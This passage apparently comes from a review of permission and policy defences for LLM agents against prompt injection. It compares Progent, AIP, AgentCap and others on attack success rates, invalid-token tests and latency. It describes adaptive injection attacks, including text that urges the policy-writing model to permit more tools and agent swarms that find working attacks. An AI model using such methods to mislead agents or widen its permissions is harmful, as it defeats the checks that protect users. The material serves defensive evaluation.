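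The averages can also hide weak spots. A few AgentDojo requests leave the choice of action to something the agent will read, as with Alice's to-do list. With DeepSeek-v4-Flash running the agent under Progent, adapted attacks succeeded in 5 of 24 such cases, compared with 13 of 365 others. The 24 cases come from only four user tasks, so the rate is uncertain. A higher rate makes sense for these requests, because a policy has to allow more actions when the user hasn't said what to do.

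Shi and colleagues tested their own system, Progent, against three adaptive attacks, including text that asked the policy-writing model to allow more tools. Attack success rose only slightly, even when every expansion was approved. Narisetty and colleagues tried a similar attack with their small model. Progent reduced the standard attack's success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the adapted attack succeeded against Progent in 2.6% of cases. They suspect that the wording aimed at the policy-writing model also made the text less persuasive to the agent, so the lower figure may reflect a weak attack. They did not test attacks that use only permitted calls.

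Unusually, Narisetty and colleagues ran the whole experiment three times. Averaged over all the tasks, the results with Progent hardly changed between runs, but without Progent, attack success on the Slack tasks had a standard deviation of 6.2 points across runs with identical settings. This variation is a reason to distrust small differences in the single-run studies. Suresh and Gao leave adaptive attackers to future work, and SEAgent's benchmark results come from fixed attacks.

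The choice of model affects what these tests can show. Progent's main results come from a version of GPT-4o released in August 2024. Newer models resist the fixed attacks better, sometimes so well that the benchmark has little left to measure. With no defence, Claude Haiku 4.5 fell for only 0.3% of the fixed attacks in the tests by Ma and colleagues. That doesn't make the model safe from new attacks. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026) reports that groups of cooperating AI agents could still find attacks that worked on the most robust models it tested.

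### AIP's rejected tokens

Prakash tested AIP with invalid tokens instead of injected text, making 100 attempts in each of six categories. AIP rejected all 600. An ordinary signed token without AIP's delegation rules stopped the attempts in four of the six categories.

| Attempt | AIP | Ordinary signed token |
|---|---|---|
| Use a tool outside the token's permissions | Rejected | Rejected |
| Delegate more times than allowed | Rejected | Accepted |
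| Use an expired token | Rejected | Rejected |
| Present a token signed with the wrong key | Rejected | Rejected |
| Delegate without giving a reason | Rejected | Accepted |
| Alter a token | Rejected | Rejected |

The 600 attempts are closer to six tests than to 600 independent ones, because a correct program gives the same answer each time it checks the same kind of invalid token. Like ScopeGate's bypass tests, they are useful mainly for finding programming mistakes. The two categories that only AIP caught test rules that ordinary tokens don't have. The rule about reasons is easy to satisfy, because AIP requires only that the field not be empty. None of the six categories covers a misled agent that presents a valid token for a harmful but permitted call.

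### Time per call

| System | What the test timed | Result | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCap | Issuing a token and verifying it | Medians of 0.067 ms and 0.080 ms | The trip to a gateway on another machine, and extra model steps after a refusal |
| AIP | A tool call over HTTP on one computer | 0.22 ms added on average | Delays between machines, and any check for revoked tokens |
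| Uppala's proxy | Listing the tools an agent may use | Median of 1.52 ms | Network delays, many simultaneous users, and the second check when the agent makes a call |

These figures come from different operations on different machines, so they don't show which system is fastest. The proxy, for instance, spent most of its time looking up tools in a database. Uppala describes the overhead as less than 2 ms per request, which holds for the median, but the slowest 5% of requests took more than 2.5 ms and the slowest 1% more than 4.4 ms.

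Percentages can also mislead when the original call is very short. AIP added 0.22 ms to a bare tool call, making it 74% slower, because the call alone took only 0.3 ms. Prakash also timed a job in which one agent delegated to another, both running on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Over ten runs, AIP accounted for an average of 2.35 ms out of about 2.7 seconds, or less than 0.1%.

The models take far longer than any of these checks. In Prakash's test, the two model calls averaged 1.0 and 1.7 seconds, each as long as several thousand rounds of issuing and verifying an AgentCap token. Designs in which a model writes the rules add more of these calls. Narisetty and colleagues found that writing and updating Progent's policies increased the number of model calls per task about fifteenfold. AgentCap avoids those calls by using policies prepared in advance, but its timings don't include the hours that someone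 spends writing them. None of the figures includes the wait for a person to answer an approval prompt.
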